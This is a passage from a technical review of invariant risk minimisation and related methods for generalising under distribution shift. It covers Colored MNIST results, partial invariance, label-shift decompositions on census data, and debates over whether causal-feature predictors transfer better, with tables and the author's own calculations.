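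The number of environments could matter even more than λ. With equal label noise, Choe and colleagues found that adding environments reduced test accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% with two to 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten, with p ranging from 0.1 to 0.3 in every case. They suggest that the decline comes from the narrower gaps between neighbouring environments. Even when the label noise is nominally equal, the observed flip rates vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.006 for ten environments of 5,000 images each. Unequal flip rates in three or more environments generally leave linear-constraint IRM with only the zero predictor, yet the trained networks still classified images reasonably well, although their confidence is unknown. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with deliberately unequal label noise in more than two environments.

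Increasing the number of classes reduced IRMv1's accuracy even without a shift. IRMv1 reached 62.0% with the digits divided into five classes and 58.6% with each digit as its own class, while the greyscale network stayed near 72%. The two-class shape-noise curve may therefore look better than it would with more classes.

Training adds further uncertainty. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) reports that IRMv1 is highly sensitive to its initial settings, especially on benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that processing the whole training set at each step, as Choe and colleagues did, tends to leave IRM methods in poor local optima. Switching to batches of about 1,000 images raised IRMv1's average accuracy on the standard task from 67.1% to 68.3% and made it more consistent across test environments. They also found that nearly every IRM method lost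 accuracy once the hidden layers had more than 390 units.

Choe and colleagues were more cautious in the slides for their 2020 workshop talk than in the paper's conclusion. They list unstable optimisation and the need for sufficiently diverse training environments as limitations of IRMv1, and add that ERM might work just as well if the training examples are that diverse. They also say the method is not directly applicable to many existing real-world datasets.

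### Later experiments with noise

No published work appears to have replicated the shape-noise curve. Later work has mostly varied the amount of label noise rather than the difference between environments. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) trained convolutional networks on Colored MNIST at different noise levels. With almost no noise, ERM was competitive with IRM. As the noise increased, ERM's accuracy fell much faster than IRM's because ERM memorised more of the wrong labels. IRM resisted memorising them even after 20,000 training steps at 25% noise.

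The low-noise result agrees with one from Choe and colleagues, who removed the label noise entirely and found ERM slightly ahead of IRMv1 (92.7% to 91.0%). Grunenwald and colleagues also raised the label noise in their text datasets while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. ERM came to depend on the shortcuts and failed when they reversed, while IRM was largely unaffected. In these studies IRM tolerates a noisy causal relationship well, but it does not follow that it tolerates one that is noisier in one environment than in another.

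Jin and colleagues come closest to testing that. They left the first training environment of Colored MNIST clean and added Gaussian noise to the images in the second, where colour is the stronger predictor. The label flip rate was 0.25 in every environment.

| Noise variance in the second training environment | ERM, clean test images | IRMv1, clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 67.5% |
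| 0.5 | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 31.2% |

IRMv1 loses nearly all its advantage over ERM at a variance of 0.5 and falls behind at 1. Its individual runs were within 7 points of one another without noise but ranged from 17.4% to 50.7% at a variance of 0.5, so the average at that variance is a poor guide to how any one network performs.

This failure is consistent with the two-bit model, in which IRM relies more on colour when shape is less informative in the environment where colour is more informative. Blurring the digits in the second environment probably has that effect, since a network can still judge an image's overall colour when the digit's outline is hard to make out. But the shift is large, because the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 (a variance of 0.5) on pixels whose brightness normally runs from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues did not try smaller amounts in this experiment.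 The noise also reveals which environment an image came from, so a network can learn to treat the two environments differently. It can't do this when only the labels are flipped, because that doesn't change the images.

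## Partial invariance: keeping causal features whose effect varies

A causal feature whose effect varies slightly is usually still worth using, but strict invariance discards it. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that invariance is unattainable if the environment directly affects the label, and that enforcing it may remove information useful for robust prediction. The protection gained in exchange can be modest. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) notes that existing theory guarantees invariant models a bounded risk after certain shifts, but not necessarily a low one.

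Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, study this cost directly. They start from a variant of the 2019 regression example:

Y = X₁ + c·X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise of variance 1

X₁ is a stable cause of Y, X₂ is a cause whose effect, c, is 1 in some environments and −1 in others, and X₃ is spurious. X₁, X₂ and the noise in Y all have variance σ², which differs between environments. The only invariant predictor across all these environments is X₁ with a coefficient of 1. Its mean squared error is 2σ², while a predictor that also used X₂ with the right sign would have an error of σ².

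This shift is very large. If the two values of c are equally common, the best fixed weight on X₂ is zero, so dropping X₂ loses accuracy only if the user knows c. Suppose instead that the shift is slight, with c equal to 1.05 in half the environments and 0.95 in the others, and that X₃ is left out. A predictor that gives both causes a weight of 1 has an error of 1.0025σ², and knowing c would barely reduce it. By the author's calculation, the IRM constraint still excludes X₂, which raises the error to about 2σ².

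### The over-constraint lemma and small shifts

Choraria and colleagues turn the example into a lemma about any number of causal features. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weight wᵢ of feature i may differ between environments, except for the first feature, whose weight never changes. For a predictor with weights vᵢ, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises has the size

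2 · |Σᵢ (vᵢ² − wᵢvᵢ)|

The lemma says that if λ is infinite, IRM keeps only the first feature. It assumes that in at least one training environment, every other feature has no effect at all. The proof sets v₁ to its correct value, which removes the first term. In the special environment, what remains is the sum of vᵢ² over the other features, and this is zero only if they all have zero weight. (Strictly, the zero predictor also satisfies the constraint, and there may be others, but they have a higher loss.)

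An effect that is zero in one environment and 1 in another has shifted by its entire size, so the lemma as stated doesn't cover slight shifts. It also doesn't cover the example with c = ±1, where the effect is never zero. Choraria and colleagues satisfied the lemma's assumption in a synthetic experiment with 20 features and λ = 1,000 by switching the effects of half the features on in two environments and off in two. IRM suppressed those features, as the lemma predicts.

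The same penalty formula can be used to work out what slight shifts do. This calculation is the author's own. The constraint says that Σ vᵢ² = Σ wᵢvᵢ in every environment, and the left side is the same in all of them. Subtracting one environment's equation from another's therefore leaves

Σᵢ (difference in wᵢ) · vᵢ = 0

Dividing every difference by a thousand does not change which predictors satisfy this equation, because only the direction of the shift matters. Each additional environment generally rules out one more direction. Two environments are enough to eliminate a single varying feature. With ten varying features, two environments remove on average only a tenth of the variance those features explain, provided that the shifts are random and unrelated to the effects. Eleven environments remove all of it. So, given enough environments, the lemma's conclusion holds even for tiny shifts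 and without the special environment.

A finite λ softens this. For example, suppose two causes each have variance 1. One has a constant effect of 1, and the other has an effect of 1 + δ in one environment and 1 − δ in the other. The table gives the global minimum of the IRMv1 objective at λ = 100 (author's calculation). The last two columns give the average squared error above the noise.

| δ | Weight on the stable cause | Weight on the varying cause | Excess error, IRMv1 | Excess error, ERM |
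|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

With a single feature and the same λ, the solution jumped at δ = 0.05. With a stable cause alongside, the varying feature's weight declines smoothly but quickly. The lost weight is about 2λδ² for very small shifts. The feature has lost half its weight at δ = 0.05 and four-fifths when its effect varies by 10%.

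ERM does much better in every row after the first because this example has no spurious feature. Choraria and colleagues also concede that ERM should beat both IRM and their alternative to IRM in their own simplified setting. Their case for invariance depends on data in which the learner must separate causal features from spurious ones.

Under an older worst-case criterion, small shifts change the solution in proportion to their size. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) looks for effects present in every group of the data by maximising the explained variance in the group where it is lowest. *Magging* (2014) describes the solution as the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the groups' coefficient vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them. For c = ±1, the hull runs from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the closest point is (1, 0), as with IRM. For c = 1 ± δ, the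 closest point is (1, 1 − δ), so the feature is kept with a coefficient equal to its weakest effect.

However, this criterion does not reject X₃. If σ² is 10 in every environment, a regression on all three variables gives X₃ a weight of about 0.91 in each one, and every point in the hull has that same weight on X₃. A user who expects X₃ to change at test time still needs a way to tell it apart from X₂.

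### Training on similar environments

Choraria and colleagues propose partial invariance (P-IRM), which requires invariance only within groups of similar environments. In the example with c = ±1, the learner would put the environments with c = 1 in one group and those with c = −1 in another. X₂ is then stable within each group, while X₃ is still unstable as long as σ² varies. If the user knows which group a new environment resembles, that group's predictor can use both causes.

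Partial invariance has two variants. In the partitioned one, the learner trains only on environments close to the one where the model will be used, and applies the invariance penalty to those. In the conditioned one, it minimises the loss over all training environments but applies the penalty only to the close ones. The conditioned variant wastes less data, which matters most for large networks.

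Lowering λ would also let the model keep X₂. In an earlier paper, *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) compared this with splitting the environments into groups, using 24 artificial environments with two classes each. In the most closely spaced design, each environment's class means lay 0.1 above those of the one before, so the best threshold between the classes moved from 1.5 in the first environment to 3.8 in the last. Splitting the environments into more groups lowered the overall error but made errors less equal across environments, and reducing λ gave a similar tradeoff. Choraria and colleagues object to reducing λ because it also weakens the protection against variables like X₃, whose changes can make the error arbitrarily large.

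For small shifts, grouping works by reducing the variation that the penalty acts on. In the table above, halving δ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the weight on the varying cause from 0.19 to 0.50. But similar environments probably also have similar spurious relationships. In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, the weight on colour is roughly proportional to the shape-noise gap divided by the colour gap, so grouping that halves both gaps has no benefit under the hard constraint. P-IRM helps most when causal effects are similar within a group but spurious relationships still differ.

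### The information that grouping needs

Finding the right group of environments without outside information means searching over subsets, and the number of subsets grows exponentially. The theory therefore assumes an oracle that identifies the environments that differ from a chosen reference environment in the weights of at most m features. Each weight is drawn at random from a finite set of values. Choraria and colleagues prove that the oracle's group will probably share the weight of a feature of interest if that weight has fewer possible values than the others, which makes the feature closer to invariant.

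For example, suppose there are 20 features, one of which is exactly stable. The feature of interest has two possible weights, the other 18 have four each, and m = 4. For a group of five environments, the bound implies that the probability of all five sharing the right weight is at least about 53%. The result also requires another special environment, in which the stable feature and the feature of interest have their usual effects and the other 18 have none.

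Such groups are very rare in this model. By this report's calculation, a random environment has about one chance in 500,000 of sharing the right weight and differing from the reference in at most four others. The published formula gives about 8%, apparently because it uses the probability that a weight stays the same instead of the probability that it changes. For d inputs and a representation of rank r, the theorem requires a group of more than d − r + d/r environments. With 20 inputs and rank 2, the group must have more than 28 environments, and finding them would take about 14 million training environments. Choraria and colleagues call the worst-case number infeasible even with their own formula. They note that in practice IRM can often find the required invariances from two environments, and they expect the same of P-IRM.

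The oracle is also badly suited to slight shifts, because it counts how many weights differ, regardless of how much. A change from 1 to 0.99 counts the same as a change from 1 to −1. If every causal effect differs a little in every environment, no environment is close to any other by this measure.

In practice, Choraria and colleagues group environments using metadata such as dates, which give a natural ordering. They assume that relationships drift over time and that recent environments resemble future ones most. They acknowledge that choosing the groups is not trivial for other kinds of data.

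### Real-data tests of P-IRM

The clearest test predicts house prices from 32 numerical features. The training environments are the six decades of construction from 1910 to 1970, and the test environments are the four from 1970 to 2010. Of the training data, P-IRM uses only houses built from 1930 to 1970. Two text tasks also split the data by date. One classifies terms in computer science papers into six categories, training on papers from 1980 to 2009 and testing on those from 2010 to 2016. The other predicts which of two conferences published a paper, training on 2006 to 2017 and testing on 2018 to 2020. For each task, Choraria and colleagues also trained ERM on the recent data alone, which separates the effect of choosing recent data from the effect of the penalty.

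| Task and measure | ERM, all periods | ERM, recent periods | IRM, all periods | Best P-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, average squared error | 0.475 | 0.431 | 0.522 | 0.427 |
| House prices, worst decade | 1.037 | 0.963 | 1.129 | 0.873 |
| Scientific terms, accuracy | 80.0% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Conference, accuracy | 86.2% | 87.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% |

P-IRM clearly beats IRM at predicting house prices, but most of its advantage over ordinary ERM in average error comes from training only on recent decades. That restriction alone lowers ERM's average error by 0.044. Adding the penalty lowers it by another 0.004, less than P-IRM's spread of 0.009 over five runs. The penalty has a larger effect in the worst decade, where restricting the data lowers the error by 0.074 and adding the penalty lowers it by a further 0.090, several times the spread of 0.024.

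Applied to all six decades, the same penalty raises the average error by 0.047 and the worst-decade error by 0.092. It therefore hurts over a wide range of environments and helps somewhat over a narrow one, as expected if the causal effects drift. Ordinary shrinkage of the coefficients might also have reduced the worst-decade error, but Choraria and colleagues did not compare against it. The results also depend on the starting year, and an appendix plot shows a best year for both ERM and IRM. If 1930 was chosen because it gave the lowest test error, the gains are somewhat overstated.

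The conditioned variant is less successful on house prices, where its average error of 0.490 is lower than IRM's but higher than ERM's. Choraria and colleagues attribute this to the small linear model, which has far fewer parameters than examples and so gains little from extra data.

On the scientific terms task, the conditioned variant of P-IRM scores highest, at 81.2%. It beats ERM by 1.2 percentage points, but this is about one and a half standard errors with three runs each, and the variant is the best of four versions of P-IRM. When both methods use only papers from 2000 to 2009, P-IRM scores 80.7% and ERM 80.4%. On the conference task, using only recent papers improves ERM by 1.3 points and adding the penalty gives another 0.7, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs. These differences are too small to establish that the penalty helps with text.

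The image results are noisier still. MetaShift groups photographs by context, such as a dog on a shelf or a cat on a rug. Choraria and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and varied the distance between the training contexts and the test context. Averaged over four distances, the two main versions of P-IRM scored 72.9% and 73.5%, compared with 62.4% for ERM and between 66% and 69% for ERM on the closer contexts. But each figure comes from three runs, and the standard deviations reach 18 points. Adding a few training images (10% of those in the farther environment) cut P-IRM's accuracy from 96.0% to 71.0% at the smallest distance and raised it from 48.7% to 72.7% at the second largest distance, where plain IRM scored 75.7%.

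Another test on the same collection kept the contexts but changed their proportions. ERM had the best average accuracy of the three methods both when the minority contexts supplied 12% of the training images (81.6%, against 73.7% for the best P-IRM) and when they supplied 1% (74.4% against 68.7%). Splitting a small dataset leaves less data to learn from, and Choraria and colleagues recommend IRM or ERM when data is limited.

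### Refitting the unstable part

Grouping by date treats old data as either relevant or irrelevant. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) instead splits a time-varying linear relationship into a stable part and a part that changes over time. It estimates the stable part from all the historical data and the changing part from a small amount of recent labelled data. In the example with X₁ and X₂, it would estimate the coefficient on X₁ from the whole history and c from recent observations alone.

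The stable part's prediction must be uncorrelated with its own error at every time. For variables with mean zero, this is the linear IRM constraint. The stable part on its own is therefore as conservative as IRM, but here it is only the starting point. The split need not follow individual variables, so a combination of two features can be stable even if neither feature is.

In one simulation with ten predictors, the relationship was stable in seven dimensions and varied in three. Lazzaretto and colleagues estimated the stable part from 6,000 past observations and refitted the varying part on recent windows of 30. During training, the stable part explained less variance than ordinary least squares or the maximin estimate, but after the relationship shifted, it explained more than either. Combining the two parts also beat least squares fitted to the recent windows alone, because it left fewer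 coefficients to estimate from the same 30 observations.

This design suits effects that vary a lot. Suppose an effect only moves between 0.95 and 1.05. Estimating it afresh from 30 observations, with predictor and noise both of variance 1, gives a standard error of about 0.18 (author's calculation), while the historical average of 1 is off by at most 0.05. A method for slight shifts should therefore pull the recent estimate towards that average, whereas the decomposition starts from zero in the unstable directions.

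### When the effects of the label are stable

Labels from the new environment are often unavailable. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* shows how to keep using causes whose effect has changed when the user has only unlabelled inputs from that environment. The mechanisms that generate the label and most other variables may change arbitrarily, but the label must influence certain of its effects, which the paper calls invariant children, in the same way across environments. IRM was designed to avoid relying on this kind of variable, since the spurious feature in the 2019 example was an effect of the label.

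Suppose a new hospital wants to estimate the probability that a patient of a given age has a disease. The relationship between age and disease has changed since training, but a blood test still responds to the disease in the same way. At this age, the reading averages 10 in sick patients and 4 in healthy ones. If the average over all patients of this age in the new hospital is 5.5, the proportion who are sick must be (5.5 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 25%. The hospital can calculate this without diagnosing any of its own patients.

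In general, the method expresses the probability of each label as a fixed function of the chosen inputs and the average values of the invariant children given those inputs. It learns the function from labelled training data and the averages from the unlabelled new data. With L possible labels, it needs L − 1 suitable children, unless the user assumes a particular form for the probabilities, such as a logistic model. The children's other direct causes must be among the chosen inputs. The label may have hidden causes, as long as they don't also influence those children.

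The idea developed from regression, where *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) found similar fixed relationships for linear models in which the label's own coefficients change. *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (Goddard, Du and Xiang, 2024) extended this to binary labels, and the 2026 paper extends it to several classes.

Since the causal graph is usually unknown, the algorithm tries each combination of children and inputs. It scores a combination by its estimated error in the new environment plus a penalty for how much the children's average residuals differ between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so larger problems need a random or greedy search.

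In simulations, the effects of the causes ranged from 1 to 2 in training and from −4 to 0 at test. With two labels and one invariant child, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for a neural network and 50% for stabilised regression, an invariance method related to ICP. It also performed best with up to six labels, though its accuracy fell when there was only one child.

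The real data come from a light tunnel, a tabletop apparatus in which sensors measure light from an LED after it passes through polarisers. The task is to classify the brightness of the LED's green component into three levels. The three environments restrict the brightness to a low, medium or high range, and each is the test environment in turn. Over 1,000 random subsamples, the neural-network version of the method was the most accurate in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network reached at most about 50% accuracy on the low and high ranges and 25% on the medium one.

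The baselines are rather easy to beat because they learn only from the labelled training environments and cannot use the unlabelled test inputs. IRM is not among them. The physics of the apparatus also keeps the sensors' response fixed while the brightness changes, so the central assumption holds almost by construction. All the shifts in the label's mechanism are large, which demonstrates the method's main strength but leaves its sensitivity to small violations untested.

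Such violations would occur in the children. Suppose the new hospital's blood test reads 0.3 too high for everyone. The average becomes 5.8, and the estimated proportion of sick patients rises from 25% to 30%. The error is the drift divided by the difference between the two groups' averages, so it grows in proportion to the drift and is larger when the child is less informative. If sick patients averaged 5 instead of 10, the same drift would raise the estimate from 25% to 55% and reverse the decision.

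The paper's bound on the test error contains a term of this kind, which is zero when the children's mechanisms are identical across environments and increases as they diverge. The bound does not show how far the mechanisms can diverge before the search over combinations selects the wrong children. The paper leaves for future work a treatment of approximate invariance with guarantees that weaken smoothly as the violation grows.

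## How far causal relationships shift in real data, and what causal predictors gain

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 tolerated a shape-noise gap of 0.05 but fell to chance performance at 0.1. Whether that is enough in practice depends on how much the relationship between causes and labels differs between real hospitals, states or years. Tabular data give the clearest measurements of this difference, because every feature has a name and the same survey often covers many places.

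Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared pairs of environments in five tabular datasets. Three come from a US Census Bureau survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. For each pair, they trained models in one environment, the source, and tested them in the other, the target.

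Accuracy can fall between source and target for two reasons. The inputs may change, so that the target contains more cases that are hard to predict. The distribution of the label given the inputs may also change, so that people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes in the target than in the source.

### Separating the two kinds of shift

To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues used a decomposition by Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky. The label given the inputs can only be compared for inputs that occur in both environments. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to

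p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. This is large only where both p and q are large. The method then moves from source to target in steps. It starts by replacing the source inputs with the shared inputs, while the labels still follow the source relationship. It next keeps the shared inputs and switches to the target relationship, and the accuracy lost at this step is the part due to a change in the label given the inputs. Finally it replaces the shared inputs with the target inputs. Nobody has to estimate the densities themselves, because a classifier that distinguishes source rows from target rows supplies the necessary weights.

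The table shows the results for seven pairs. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to the label given the inputs | Same, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Moved house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
| Taxi rides | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
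| Public insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Public insurance | New York in 2010, in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0 |

The last column can be compared roughly with the shape-noise gap. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that predicts from shape loses exactly five points of accuracy when the flip rate rises by 0.05. In general, the accuracy lost to a change in the label given the inputs is at most the average change in the label's probability over the shared inputs, and it can be smaller because gains on some inputs can offset losses on others. For people with the same recorded characteristics, the probability of a high income therefore differs between California and Puerto Rico by at least nine points on average, apart from estimation error.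 The values for all five geographical pairs are above the five points that IRMv1 tolerated, and three are above the ten points at which its accuracy fell to chance.

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, so they are not a random sample. Across 169 pairs, they report that changes in the label given the inputs accounted for more than half of the fall in accuracy in 87.2% of cases, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Their introduction says 80% of the pairs were primarily of this kind. They describe the 169 as pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, but they also give 169 as the number of all possible pairs, and the fall between 2010 and 2017 was only 6.4 points. If they did exclude the smaller falls, the percentages show why accuracy falls when it falls a lot, but not how often the relationship changes.

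Some shifts in real data are slight. Over seven years in New York, the change in the distribution of the label given the inputs lowered performance by less than one point. Liu and colleagues also examined five common benchmarks that divide people by sex and race. They trained a model on the largest group and compared its error on the smallest group with that of the best model for the smallest group. The difference was small, so the model's decisions mostly transferred to the smallest group, though its probabilities may have transferred less well.

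Liu and colleagues conjecture that such shifts are rarer in images and text, because a picture usually contains most of what determines its label, but all their data are tabular. They make an exception for severe labelling noise, the kind of shift that Choe and colleagues created in Colored MNIST.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the label given the inputs are still the most common kind of shift. Methods that minimise the worst loss over a set of possible distributions did no better than ordinary training, and the choice of model class and settings affected performance more than the size of that set.

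### Why the causal mechanism may not have changed

The distribution of the label given all the recorded features can change between environments even when the causal mechanism stays the same, because the cause that shifted may be missing from the data. Suppose that in every environment, fluent English raises a graduate's chance of earning more than $50,000 from 30% to 80%. If 95% of graduates are fluent in one place and 40% in another, then 77.5% of graduates earn that much in the first place and 50% in the second. If the data doesn't record fluency, education appears to have a different effect in the two places, although the mechanism is identical.

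A missing variable seems to explain the largest part of the shift between California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each place and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly graduates in occupations such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs require communication, so they added a column for English proficiency from the survey. This reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, though the column may also stand in for other differences between the two places. It produced no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, so which variable is missing depends on the environments being compared.

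A missing cause harms IRM as much as a changed mechanism does, because either one makes the expected label given the recorded causes differ between environments. The remedies differ, though, because an analyst can sometimes collect a missing variable. More target data can also help if the analyst knows which cases to sample. In the income example, adding 250 people from the group on whom the models disagreed improved accuracy more than adding 250 people chosen at random.

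A measured shift in the label given the inputs can also come from spurious features. In the original Colored MNIST, the causal relationship is exactly invariant. But the author calculates that, in the two-bit version, the decomposition attributes 87% of the accuracy lost by a model that follows colour to a change in the label given the inputs, because the inputs include colour. The share for California and Puerto Rico is almost the same. IRM is designed to handle the Colored MNIST shift, but not one caused by a missing variable.

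Spurious features probably explain a smaller part of the change in the income data, since education, occupation and working hours are all plausible causes of income. Their role in the other tasks is harder to judge. The figures therefore show that relationships between recorded features and labels often change by more than IRMv1 tolerated, but not how much of the change involves causal features.

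### Causal features compared with all features

A more direct approach is to choose the causal features in advance and check whether they predict better in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They grouped each task's features by consulting existing research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They classified a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected the feature. A broader group of arguably causal features also included those that plausibly but uncertainly affected the label, or that might both affect it and be affected by it. For some tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the label affects.

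In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are groups defined by race. Of 25 features, four are causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features include these four as well as obesity, diet and exercise, which are only arguably causal because a diagnosis may lead people to change their habits. High blood pressure and stroke are among the six anti-causal features.

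Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several specialised methods on each group of features. They tuned each method with data from the training environments, then measured its accuracy in those environments and in a new one. In all 16 tasks, the best predictor using all features was more accurate than the best predictor using causal features, in both the training and new environments. Predictors using the arguably causal features had accuracy between the two. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in new environments.

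The lower accuracy of causal predictors is unsurprising, since a predictor that discards almost all the features will usually be less accurate. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, only five of the 7,491 features are causal. The results on stability are more awkward for causal prediction, because accuracy fell between environments at least as much for causal predictors as for predictors that used every feature, and tended to fall more. However, this is not a clean test of invariance, because accuracy can be lower in one environment even when the relationship is exactly the same, if more people there have close to a 50% chance of either outcome.

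On the eight tasks with enough training environments for methods such as IRM and V-REx, these methods typically performed within the range of ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal features, so they did not improve on using all the data. ICP and other algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or selected features that did no better than the arguably causal group. Nastl and Hardt tuned the methods for accuracy in the training environments, which may have favoured weak invariance penalties. Their results are therefore better evidence about IRM as a practitioner would probably use it than about IRM with a strong penalty.

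Nastl and Hardt think their results are consistent with causal theory. The theory guarantees that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount, all direct causes are recorded and the label's mechanism stays fixed. They doubt that ordinary tabular data meet these conditions. Their simulations also suggest that features must shift strongly before causal predictors outperform others. The shift in the diabetes task may be too mild. Liu and colleagues found that models transferred well between demographic groups in a benchmark drawn from the same health survey, although the two studies define the groups differently.

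### Whether the causal labels were right

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the comparison did not test causal theory fairly. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors, using the measurements of each feature's shift from Nastl and Hardt's appendix. Many features classed as causal or arguably causal were among those whose relationship to the label shifted most. These included race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or vision in the public insurance task. Many of the other features hardly shifted. The causal predictor therefore had to rely on unstable features, while a predictor that used every feature could also rely on stable non-causal ones.

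Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables confounded the relationships. Nastl and Hardt had checked that misclassifying any single feature would not change their findings, but this check does not account for several errors at once or for a missing cause. They had also acknowledged that confounding was possible.

Another explanation is that the causal effects themselves vary. Race may well affect income more in one place than in another. Machlanski and colleagues treat a large shift as contradicting the principle that causal mechanisms are invariant, but if a feature counts as causal only when its effect is stable, the principle becomes true by definition. Someone deciding whether to use IRM doesn't need to choose among the three explanations, because under each of them the features that an informed analyst would call causal did not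 have an invariant relationship to the label.

To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 at test, the predictor that uses everything is better. If s is −1, the predictor that uses x alone is better. (Taken literally, the equation makes r a cause of y with an unstable effect, like the varying cause in the example by Choraria and colleagues.)

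They tried only these two values of s, but the errors for values in between can be calculated. Suppose x and r are uncorrelated, all features have mean zero, and V is the variance of b·r. At test, the predictor that uses all features has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²·V, and the predictor that uses x alone has 1 + s²·V. The predictor that uses all features is therefore better whenever s is above one half. If the effect of r weakened by 10%, to s = 0.9, discarding r would increase the error above the noise from 0.01·V to 0.81·V. Machlanski and colleagues say more generally that a small shift may not remove the advantage of a predictor that uses spurious correlations.

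*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) evaluates its method for finding causal features against Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes, so errors in those lists would make the evaluation wrong too. The paper also relates its results to an earlier finding that restricting a model to causal variables reduces its accuracy.

### How the value of a causal predictor depends on the size of the shift

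A linear example in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) makes the dependence on shift size exact. The label is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

and two further features are effects of the label, X₃ = Y + noise and X₄ = Y + noise. All the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Between source and target, the averages of X₁ and X₂ and the offset of X₃ increase by t, while X₄ keeps the same relationship to Y. The paper compares it to skin cancer, with causes such as sun exposure and symptoms that may or may not look different in a new group of patients.

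The causal predictor is X₁ + X₂. Its squared error is 1, whatever the value of t. The predictor that uses all the features is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, which averages three separate estimates of Y and so reduces the error to 1/3 in the source. In the target, the offset in X₃ moves this prediction by t/3, so the error is

1/3 + t²/9

This is below 1 when t is less than √6, or about 2.45. Since X₃ has a standard deviation of 2 in the source, it has to shift by more than one standard deviation before the causal predictor becomes better than the all-feature predictor. A predictor that uses the causes and X₄ has an error of 1/2 at every t. By the paper's calculation, the all-feature predictor beats it when t is below √(3/2), or about 1.22. So for a wide range of shifts, using only the causes is safe but gives a larger error than necessary.

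IRM does not find the causal predictor here if the training environments differ only in X₁. The relationship between X₃ and the label is then the same in every training environment, and according to the paper, IRM gives the same predictor as ordinary training on all the features. ICP returns only X₁, which is a true cause but predicts the label poorly. By the author's calculation, the predictor that uses X₁ alone has an error of 2 + t², which is higher than the other predictors' errors at every t.

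The example does not cover a shift in the label's own mechanism, and neither does the paper's more general result for linear models, in which the error of a non-invariant predictor grows like t² and that of an invariant one stays constant. The example can easily be extended by adding a constant s to the equation for Y in the target, so that people with the same causes have a higher average outcome than before. The errors, again by the author's calculation, become 1 + s² for the causal predictor, 1/2 + s²/4 for the causes with X₄, and 1/3 + (s − t)²/9 for all the features.

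| Shift in the label's mechanism, s | Shift in X₃, t | Causes only | Causes and X₄ | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

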